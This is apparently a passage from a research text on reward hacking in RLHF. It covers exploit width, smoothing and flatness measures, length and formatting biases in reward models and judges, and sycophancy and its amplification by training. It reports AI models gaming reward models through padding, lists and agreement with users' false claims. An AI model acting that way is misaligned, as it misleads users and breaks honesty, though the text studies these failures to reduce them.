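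Width over evaluators also depends on which evaluators are used. When Llama 405B replaced people as the judge of attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, it confirmed only 24 per cent of them. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacks may also fool AI judges. They also counted a preference only if the judge gave it in both orders of presentation, which lowers the figure. But under the same rule, Llama 405B confirmed 99 and 82 per cent of the attacks on the other two models. A weakness shared by Llama 405B and Llama-Nemotron 70B would explain the gap, and their names suggest a common ancestor.

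Width over responses likewise depends on the kind of edit. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a set of paired responses for testing reward models, and checked whether the models still preferred the better response in each pair. In the mathematics pairs, the better response always gave its final answer in a typeset box and the worse one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent, so the model had evidently learned to favour the box as well as the right answer. The bonus for the box would survive any rewording of the working that left the box alone, but removing the box would eliminate it.

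Padding, unlike the gibberish, may also fool people. Zhang and colleagues remark that a longer and flattering response can seem more thorough and helpful even to a careful reader. A padded answer also stays long when reworded. If the reward rises steadily with length, cutting the last eighth of the answer removes only about an eighth of the bonus, whereas the same cut ruined the gibberish. Padding can also raise the reward on any prompt that leaves the length open. It is therefore plausibly broad over responses, prompts and evaluators, while the gibberish is broad only over prompts.

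None of these experiments measured width in weights, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone. In the two-weight network described earlier, any exploit would be equally wide over responses, prompts and evaluators at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the second weight tolerates only a tenth as much change at (10, 0.1).

### Smoothing three peaks

How much a robustness-seeking optimiser cares about width can be worked out exactly for peaks with a simple shape. Suppose the average proxy reward near some behaviour has the shape of a bell curve, $h\,e^{-x^2/(2w^2)}$, where $h$ is the height, $w$ sets the width and $x$ is the distance from the top in a single weight. Evolution strategies average this reward over Gaussian noise of size $s$ in the weight, an operation that Qiu and colleagues describe as a Gaussian convolution. At the centre of the peak, the average is

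$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} h\,e^{-x^2/(2w^2)}\;\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/(2s^2)}\,dx \;=\; \frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}.$$

The product of the two bell curves is another bell curve, and its area gives the peak's remaining height. If $s$ is much smaller than $w$, the peak keeps nearly all its height. It keeps 71 per cent when $s$ equals $w$ and half when $s$ is about $1.7w$.

The next example has three peaks, so far apart that none affects the others. A narrow exploit has $h = 10$ and $w = 0.1$, the intended behaviour has $h = 8$ and $w = 1$, and a broad exploit has $h = 7$ and $w = 3$. The table gives their heights after smoothing.

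| Noise size $s$ | Narrow exploit | Intended behaviour | Broad exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Without smoothing, the narrow exploit has the highest peak. Setting the formulas for two peaks equal shows that the intended behaviour overtakes the narrow exploit at $s = 0.08$ and falls behind the broad exploit at $s = 0.60$. Between those values, the filter favours the intended behaviour, as its supporters hope. Above 0.60 it favours the broad exploit, which was the lowest of the three peaks before smoothing and would never have been chosen by an optimiser that maximised the proxy reward and could find all three.

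The optimiser therefore ranks behaviours by height and width together. With very large noise, the ranking approaches that of $h \times w$, which is 1 for the narrow exploit, 8 for the intended behaviour and 21 for the broad exploit. The formula doesn't depend on whether the designers wanted a behaviour. To pick a noise size inside the window, the designers would have to know the heights and widths of the exploits and of the intended behaviour, and if they knew that much about an exploit, they could probably remove it from the reward.

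Real models have many weights, and each direction contributes its own factor of $w/\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$. If the peaks are round and have ten dimensions, the factor is raised to the tenth power, and the intended behaviour wins when $s$ is between about 0.02 and 0.17. At $s = 0.3$, the intended behaviour leads by 7.7 to 7.0 in one dimension but trails by 5.2 to 6.7 in ten. As the number of dimensions grows, both edges of this window shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number, so the upper edge stays about eight times the lower one. Qiu and colleagues used noise of 0.001 and 0.0015 on seven billion weights. We cannot tell from this example whether that is inside the window for any real exploit, because real peaks are not round and their widths are unknown.

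Sharpness-aware minimisation gives a similar result. The lowest point within a distance $\rho$ of the top of a round peak with height $h$ and width $w$ has height $h\,e^{-\rho^2/(2w^2)}$ in any number of dimensions. By this measure, the intended behaviour scores highest when $\rho$ is between 0.07 and 0.55, and the broad exploit scores highest when $\rho$ is larger.

The example overstates how well the filter works, because it treats the three behaviours as alternatives, when a model can write a correct answer and also pad it. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of a term for correctness and a term for length, and that different weights control the two. Smoothing then averages each term separately. This lowers both peaks, but the best policy is still at both, so no noise size makes the model drop the padding.

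### The same behaviour with different weights

Mathematicians of deep learning have long complained that flatness depends on how a network happens to store its function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem of the two-weight network to networks with rectifiers, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a rectifier's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so one can multiply all the weights of one layer by 10, divide those of the next by 10, and get a network that behaves identically on every input.

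The rescaling makes the second layer's gradient 10 times as large and its curvature 100 times as large, and it shrinks the first layer's by the same factors. If each layer originally contributed 1 to the squared gradient, the total rises from 2 to 100.01, so a gradient penalty would be very different for two models that compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings to make the curvature at almost any minimum as large as they liked. Defining flatness by the volume of the surrounding flat region also fails, because the rescaled copies join up into a region of infinite volume, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat.

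In the smoothing example, rescaling could shrink the intended behaviour's width from 1 to 0.1. The narrow exploit has that same width and a greater height, so it would then score higher at every noise size.

Most language models use units other than plain rectifiers, but they have similar symmetries. How much each earlier token influences the next one depends on the product of two weight matrices, so doubling the first and halving the second doesn't change the model's output.

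Several later papers fix the definition. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. In the example above, the second layer's curvature rises by a factor of 100 and its squared size falls by the same factor, so the product stays the same. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) also handles the rescaling of single neurons. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures the distance between two settings of the weights by how much the model's output probabilities differ. A rescaling that does not change the outputs therefore covers no distance and cannot change the sharpness.

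A flatness measure corrected for one symmetry can still fail under another. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines the last layer of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of that layer's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can make the flatness estimate grow without limit. The paper proposes taking the smallest value of the estimate over all these equivalent weights.

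These repairs apply to measuring flatness, and the training methods from the previous section do not use them. Qiu and colleagues add noise of the same size to every weight. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the ordinary length of the gradient. They also perturb only the middle layers of the model to keep training stable, which changes what their method treats as flat.

The methods can still be useful despite this objection. A training run starts from a particular set of weights, and nobody rescales the layers partway through, so noise of a given size has a definite effect. But an exploit's flatness depends on the weights that implement it, so the same habit of padding could be flat in one model and sharp in another. The exploit's widths over responses, prompts and evaluators do not have this problem, because they depend only on what the model writes. Neither does a KL penalty, which compares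 output distributions.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models could generalise perfectly on its artificial tasks, and it recommends reading sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is. If that carries over to rewards, it weakens the premise that intended behaviour is flat, because solving a hard problem surely takes a more complex function than adding three paragraphs to the answer.

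### Local errors and wrong targets

An error in the reward is local if neighbouring responses do not share it, and systematic if they do. One way to write the proxy is

$$\tilde R(s,a) = R^*(s,a) + b\,n(a) + \eta(s,a),$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of words in the response, $b$ is an undeserved bonus for each word, and $\eta$ is an error that jumps up and down with the exact wording. Suppose $\eta$ has a standard deviation of 1 and we average the reward over 100 rewordings of one response. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1. The rewordings are all about equally long, however, so the bonus for length is still there in full.

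A systematic error can also be too small to notice between neighbouring responses. With $b = 0.01$, ten extra words add 0.1 to the proxy reward. For two equally good answers, the Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that 52 or 53 annotators in a hundred would prefer the longer one, when the correct figure is 50. With 200 extra words, it predicts 88. Because each small step adds so little error, a search for neighbouring responses with sharply different rewards would find none.

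Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models more consistent by training them to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat prompts, this roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by editing the text, from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points. That should help against local errors. But if both versions get the same undeserved bonus for length, their scores already agree, so the training doesn't correct the bonus. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that score recorded behaviour against a written instruction. It makes the same distinction, noting that a reward model can be robust to paraphrases of the instruction and still be systematically miscalibrated.

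A defender of robust optimisation might reply that an exploit like padding isn't a hack, because if longer answers consistently get a higher reward, the designers chose the wrong target and the optimiser worked correctly. The rule-based mathematics reward described earlier, which gave more weight to formatting than to correctness, shows how hard it is to separate a hack from a badly chosen target. Ackermann and colleagues count the focus on formatting as reward hacking, yet they acknowledge that neither reward is hackable on its own. Someone else could say that the policy favoured formatting as much as the designers' reward did.

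The reply is right that no optimiser given only the proxy can detect that the designers meant something else. The fair test of a preference for flat regions is therefore whether it removes local errors, and the experiment in which a policy fooled an AI judge with brackets and tags suggests that it can.

But accepting the reply makes the claim much narrower. The argument for robust optimisation assumes that exploits occupy sharp regions. If broad exploits don't count as exploits, that assumption is true by definition, and the conclusion covers only errors that were already local. A developer who adopts the method to stop reward hacking would still release a model that pads its answers, and users would mind the padding just as much whether or not it was called an exploit.

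The reply also doesn't fit every broad exploit. It works best where the error was already in the rule or in the annotators' choices, as when people picked the longer answer. It is hard to believe that anyone taught Nemotron 340B to prefer text without punctuation. That error probably arose when the reward model scored responses unlike those in its training data, but it doesn't seem to depend on exact wording. More careful instructions to annotators would do little to prevent such errors.

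## Longer and more formatted answers

Length is the best-documented broad exploit, and its origin is clearer than that of the missing punctuation. Annotators choose the longer of two answers slightly more often. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers much longer than those the annotators compared. The reward model can learn to favour lists, technical vocabulary and vague generalities in the same way.

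### How a slight preference becomes a strong incentive

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the preference for length in three sets of training data. Always picking the longer answer would have selected the preferred one in 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT, where human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions. It would have done so in 59.6 per cent of pairs for technical questions from StackExchange, where upvotes decided the winner, and 63.1 per cent for a set of synthetic conversations.

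The reward models trained on this data relied on length far more heavily. When they scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for the technical questions and 0.67 for the conversations. This is partly because length is easy to learn. On most pairs, the reward models never became confident about which answer was better. Where they were confident, they mostly favoured the longer answer, which also accounts for most of their confident mistakes.

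Some arithmetic shows how a weak preference can produce such a high correlation. Suppose that people who see two equally good answers choose the one that is 50 tokens longer 56 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24. Now take several answers to one prompt whose lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, so that length alone gives their rewards a standard deviation of 0.24. If the reward model is so poor at detecting quality that quality contributes only 0.23, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between reward and length is

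$$\frac{0.24}{\sqrt{0.24^2 + 0.23^2}} \approx 0.72.$$

The bonus for length is still small, but it dominates because the reward model detects so little else.

Training then magnifies the effect, because length is easy to add. Suppose an exceptionally well-researched answer would earn 1 extra point, about four times as much as 50 extra tokens earn in the preference data. Better research takes knowledge that the policy may not have, but almost any language model can write 500 more tokens, which earn 2.4 points. Reinforcement learning makes the longer of the sampled answers more probable, so the next batch is longer on average, and its longest answers again score above average. The answers in WebGPT averaged 169 tokens, so the reward model soon has to extrapolate, and a learned bonus per token keeps adding reward however long the answer gets.

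A KL penalty only partly limits answer length, since the reference model already writes some long answers. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty's weight, the average WebGPT answer after training shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but technical answers shrank only from 257 to 250, and conversational ones grew from 94 to 97. In all three cases, AI judges rated the results lower than those from the ordinary penalty.

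### A reward for length alone

The same experiments are the classic evidence that length drove much of the apparent benefit of RLHF. Singhal and colleagues trained models with seven billion weights using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method older than GRPO. They sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bucket. On WebGPT, higher rewards for answers of similar length accounted for 2 per cent of the total gain in reward. The share was 27 per cent for the conversations and 53 per cent for the technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit before training.

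They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at the number of tokens $n$ and a target length $L$:

$$R(n) = 1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The table shows how often AI judges preferred each result to an answer from the model before reinforcement learning, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
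| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length reproduced nearly the whole improvement. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may have a length bias, but a preference for long answers cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training with the length formula, yet the judges liked it less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description. The results without the penalty fit this explanation, since answers on WebGPT and the conversation data were longer but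 won less often.

### Comparing answers at equal length

If judges favour length, a leaderboard that relies on them will reward models for padding. AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard of this kind, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of baseline answers. The score is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's designers had not controlled for length because people showed a similar bias in the data they analysed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much one sentence in the prompt could change the score. The model that wrote the baseline answers scores 50 per cent against itself by definition. It scored 22.9 per cent when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible.

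Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(q + c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta n}{s}\right) + d_x\right),$$

where $q$ stands for the quality of the model relative to the baseline, $d_x$ for the difficulty of instruction $x$, $\Delta n$ for the difference in length and $s$ for the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so that the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. They then set the length term to zero and compute the win rate from the other two. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model scored 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

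The correction also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people comparing answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant across the 38 models that appeared in both rankings (p = 0.07). Open-source models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with the models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

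The method is less reliable when a model nearly always writes much more than the baseline, because the regression then has few pairs of similar length to fit and the equal-length score is an extrapolation.

### Doubled length under GRPO

Current methods have not solved the problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts with a strong recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that rescales the reward by length. In the table, the Arena-Hard-Auto scores come from an AI judge that compares answers to a set of chat prompts with no correction for length, while the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

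| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

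GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. The rescaled reward produced a higher score at almost the original length, so the improvement did not require the extra 1,165 tokens. The comparison is more convincing because any length bias in the judge would have favoured the GRPO version. On the smaller model, GRPO raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points while the length-controlled score fell by 6, which shows more clearly what a judge can miss without a length correction.

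Li and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, subtracting a penalty for every token. At every penalty they tried, the policy quickly learned to write short answers and the task reward suffered. Subtraction means a response can gain reward by being short even if it is useless. Suppose a poor answer has a reward of 0.1 and 100 tokens, and a good one has a reward of 0.8 and 900 tokens. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the poor answer scores 0 and the good one scores −0.1.

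They divide the reward instead:

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\, n/\bar n},$$

where $n$ is the length of the response, $\bar n$ is the average length in its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.33$ and an average of 500 tokens, the poor answer gets 0.09 and the good one 0.50. Brevity is worth little to an answer that has little reward to protect. Using the group's average also means that a prompt which needs long answers does not incur a larger penalty for that reason.

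In the chat experiment, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so a response twice as long as its group's average lost 0.13 per cent of its reward compared with one of average length. Such a small penalty can matter because GRPO divides each response's difference from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences once all the responses score about the same. Li and colleagues also subtracted a reference answer's score from the reward model's score and passed the result through a sigmoid. For a response that leads the reference by 3 points, another point adds 0.03 to the reward, over 20 times the penalty for doubling the length. At a lead of 7 points, another point adds 0.0006, less than half that penalty. This could explain why the answers first grew and later shrank during training with the rescaled reward, while under ordinary GRPO they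 kept growing.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Length is hard to study in isolation because longer answers also tend to contain more lists, claims and technical terms. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. The model then rewrote each result without the feature, so that both versions showed traces of rewriting. For each feature, four reward models and three AI judges chose between the two versions of 100 answers, and three people voted on each pair.

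The reward models preferred lists to plain prose in 89.5 per cent of cases and wordy answers to concise ones in 60.1 per cent. The preference for lists was easier to defend, because the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. They disagreed with people more than half the time on answers full of jargon and on vague answers that made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

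All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, which showed some of the same preferences. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, a preference about as slight as the one for length in WebGPT. Across all the features, including flattery, the average correlation with the reward model's choices in the controlled pairs was +0.36, and the average correlation with people's choices was −0.12.

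The agreement on lists makes it less clear that rewarding them is an exploit. If the true reward is what people choose, a bonus for answering a one-sentence question with a list may well be correct. It is no longer correct when a policy uses lists for a condolence letter or an argument whose steps depend on one another. Reward models may also respond to smaller details. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tracks paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words that the answer repeats from the question.

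### How wide the preference for length is

Many different responses can exploit length bias. The prompt that raised AlpacaEval scores asked only for as much detail as possible, without specifying what the extra text should say. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in reward models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning. These models score longer steps higher even when the logic is unchanged.

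The preference also covers many kinds of prompt, from open questions and technical help to general chat, but it can be modest on any one prompt. With a 60 per cent preference for wordy answers, the models still scored the concise version higher in 40 per cent of cases. The preference can reverse in mathematics. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems with an incorrect answer of about 184 words and a correct answer of either 171 or 477 words. If length did not matter, a reward model would score the correct answer higher equally often in both versions. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually scored it higher when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often scored the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long.

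This also limits the width over evaluators. All five reward models had a length bias, but some favoured longer answers and others favoured shorter ones. Fein and colleagues explain that developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and may have overcorrected. Li and colleagues used one of these five reward models, and their policy doubled the length of its answers even though the developers of that model family had tried to prevent this. The two experiments used different prompts, and a reward model could penalise padding in school arithmetic while rewarding longer answers in chat. The longer chat answers may also have earned their reward through lists or added detail.

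In one task in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), reward models ranked two short scenarios. Every model preferred the longer one, and each extra token raised a scenario's log-odds of being preferred by 0.07 to 0.14. The scenarios averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words, so correcting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03. The bias looks harmless in a test like this because neither option is ever much longer than the other. If the same slope held, ten extra tokens would raise the probability of preferring the longer option from 50 per cent to between 67 and 80 per cent.

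Responses can also grow longer without a learned preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which a checklist supplied the reward. Items about whether the response contained something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and a longer response satisfies more of these items. Length can also grow when several reward models score responses together.

None of these studies measured width in weights, so the evidence is indirect. One sentence in the prompt is enough to make a model write much more, so the model can already pad before reinforcement learning. A small change to the weights might therefore make padding the default, though by the same reasoning a small change might undo it. Wang and colleagues note that direct preference optimisation also produces length shortcuts. If Ackermann's group is right that this method has no sharp peaks to avoid, length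 bias does not depend on sharp peaks.

The discussion of flatness so far has assumed that an exploit sits on a peak, but the bonus for length may be better described as a slope. Suppose that near the current weights $\theta$ the average proxy reward rises steadily, $J(\theta) = c + g\cdot\theta$, with a constant gradient $g$. The three robust objectives then become

$$J(\theta) - \rho\|g\|, \qquad J(\theta) - \gamma\|g\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\theta)$$

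for sharpness-aware minimisation, gradient regularisation and evolution strategies, respectively. Each differs from the ordinary objective only by a constant, so each has the same gradient, and the policy climbs towards longer answers just as before. The reward of a real model is not linear in its weights. For this argument to work, however, the slope only has to be steady over the small distance that the method perturbs, and a bonus that accumulates token by token is a good candidate for that.

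### When the longer answer is better

Some of the reward for length is deserved. Annotators are right to prefer a longer answer when the shorter one leaves out a necessary step. Even after the length correction on AlpacaEval, the concise answers scored 8 points below the ordinary ones, perhaps because they left out some content. In Singhal's experiment, about half of the reward gain on technical questions came from improvements at a given length, so longer answers can also be better.

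Whether extra text helps depends on what it contains. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI compared concise and verbose models that answer questions about images. Ordinary verbosity did not improve accuracy on any of eight groups of tasks. Verbose reasoning beat DatologyAI's concise model on four of the eight groups at two billion weights, but on only one at four billion. The company sells the kind of data curation that produced the concise model, so the comparison is not neutral. Li and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where the reward came from checking the final answer. On the MATH500 test, GRPO lengthened a seven-billion-weight model's solutions from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens and left accuracy at 92.1 per cent. With the rescaled reward, accuracy was 94.0 per cent at 1,764 tokens.

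Length bias is harder to remove because length is partly informative. Suppose a question needs 300 tokens for a complete answer, and each token up to that point adds 0.005 to both the true reward and the proxy. After that, the true reward stays level while the proxy keeps rising at the same rate. The proxy is correct at 300 tokens but 2.5 points too high at 800. A fixed penalty per token can't correct this, because a penalty that cancels the reward for padding also cancels the reward for completing the answer. The point where padding starts differs between questions, and an optimiser can't detect it from the proxy reward, which rises at the same rate before and after it.

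Attempts to remove length bias from the preference data have had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On the conversation data, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Results were better on the technical questions, where the trained policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and AI judges preferred its answers to those from standard training 57 per cent of the time. Even if a correction for length succeeds, the policy may still exploit something else, such as an overconfident tone.

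## Sycophancy and confident tone

A policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may still raise it by agreeing with the user or by sounding certain. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes the response less accurate. A confident tone becomes an exploit when a response expresses more certainty than the model's accuracy supports. Both exploits work because evaluators often can't tell whether an answer is right and judge it partly by how it reads. They are harder to detect than padding because length is easy to measure.

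### When agreement is a mistake

A response can be polite and still give accurate criticism, as in "The plot works well, but the second chapter gives away the murderer." Agreeing with the user is also fine when the user is right, although researchers have often measured sycophancy simply as agreement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, instead label the user's claim and grade the response. The labels include valid, refuted, unsupported, contested, and personal experience that no outsider can check. Grades run from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction. A language model does the grading, and it agreed with the majority of three human graders, all three of whom co-wrote the paper, on 275 of 299 examples.

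Agreement is therefore partly informative, as length is. If users are right in 70 per cent of conversations, a reward model that always favours agreement will be right more often than not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that preference data with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

### Five assistants and their preference data

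Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about an argument, poem or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent. The assistants could name the poet behind a famous poem when asked, but often went along with users who credited it to someone else.

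To test whether human feedback rewards this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotator's choice from these features. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3 per cent of unseen pairs, roughly matching the accuracy of a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

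Sharma and colleagues also compared responses to 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher in 45 per cent of cases. The 95 per cent figure overstates the effect of agreement. The researchers had used a reward model to pick each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details, so persuasive writing and perhaps length also raised the endorsements' scores.

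Choosing the response that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased and it repeated misattributions more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably also contributed.

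Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at three sets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma's group also used, crowdworkers chose responses as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

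| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and much of it was for agreement with valid claims. This counts against the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn to flatter them. The exception was Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured agreement most when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

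### How training amplifies a slight preference

As with length, a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect once a policy is optimised for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model endorses it with probability $p$ and corrects it otherwise. As we saw with reference resets, the best policy under a KL penalty with price $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ over the reference model's endorsements and $m_0$ its average over the corrections. Endorsements then have a total weight of $p\,m_1$ and corrections $(1-p)\,m_0$, so the new probability of endorsement is

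$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Training makes the policy more sycophantic on this prompt exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. When $\beta$ is large, so that optimisation is weak, this condition reduces to endorsements having a higher average reward than corrections.

For example, suppose the reference model endorses the false belief 20 per cent of the time, and annotators choose an endorsement over a correction 56 per cent of the time. If all endorsements get the same reward and so do all corrections, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between them is 0.24. The policy then endorses the belief 24 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 74 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$ and 97 per cent with $\beta = 0.05$. If annotators instead chose the correction 56 per cent of the time, the policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would endorse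 the belief only 2 per cent of the time. Strong optimisation can therefore make sycophancy nearly universal or nearly eliminate it, depending on whether annotators choose the endorsement more or less than half the time.

The increase also depends on how often the reference model already endorses the belief. If it does so once in a thousand responses, the same gap at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the rate only to about 1 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely protected from this increase if it is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes.

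When rewards vary within a group, the group's average reward is not enough to predict the effect of optimisation. Suppose every endorsement has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, gets 3. The average correction scores only 0.3. With $\beta = 2$, endorsement rises from 20 to 23 per cent, as the averages predict. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 4 per cent, because strong optimisation favours the rare excellent correction. A few endorsements with extremely high scores could have the opposite effect. Smoothing might remove the incentive created by those few scores, but not a small bonus that every endorsement gets.

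If the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes annotators' choices, the gap in average reward between endorsements and corrections equals the average log-odds of choosing the endorsement. Suppose 95 per cent of endorsements each beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the other 5 per cent are so offensive that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Endorsements then win 57 per cent of all comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections.

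### Reward models that favour the user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on questions with known answers. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion weights, scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the supportive responses had the higher average reward. This share was similar across the three model sizes.

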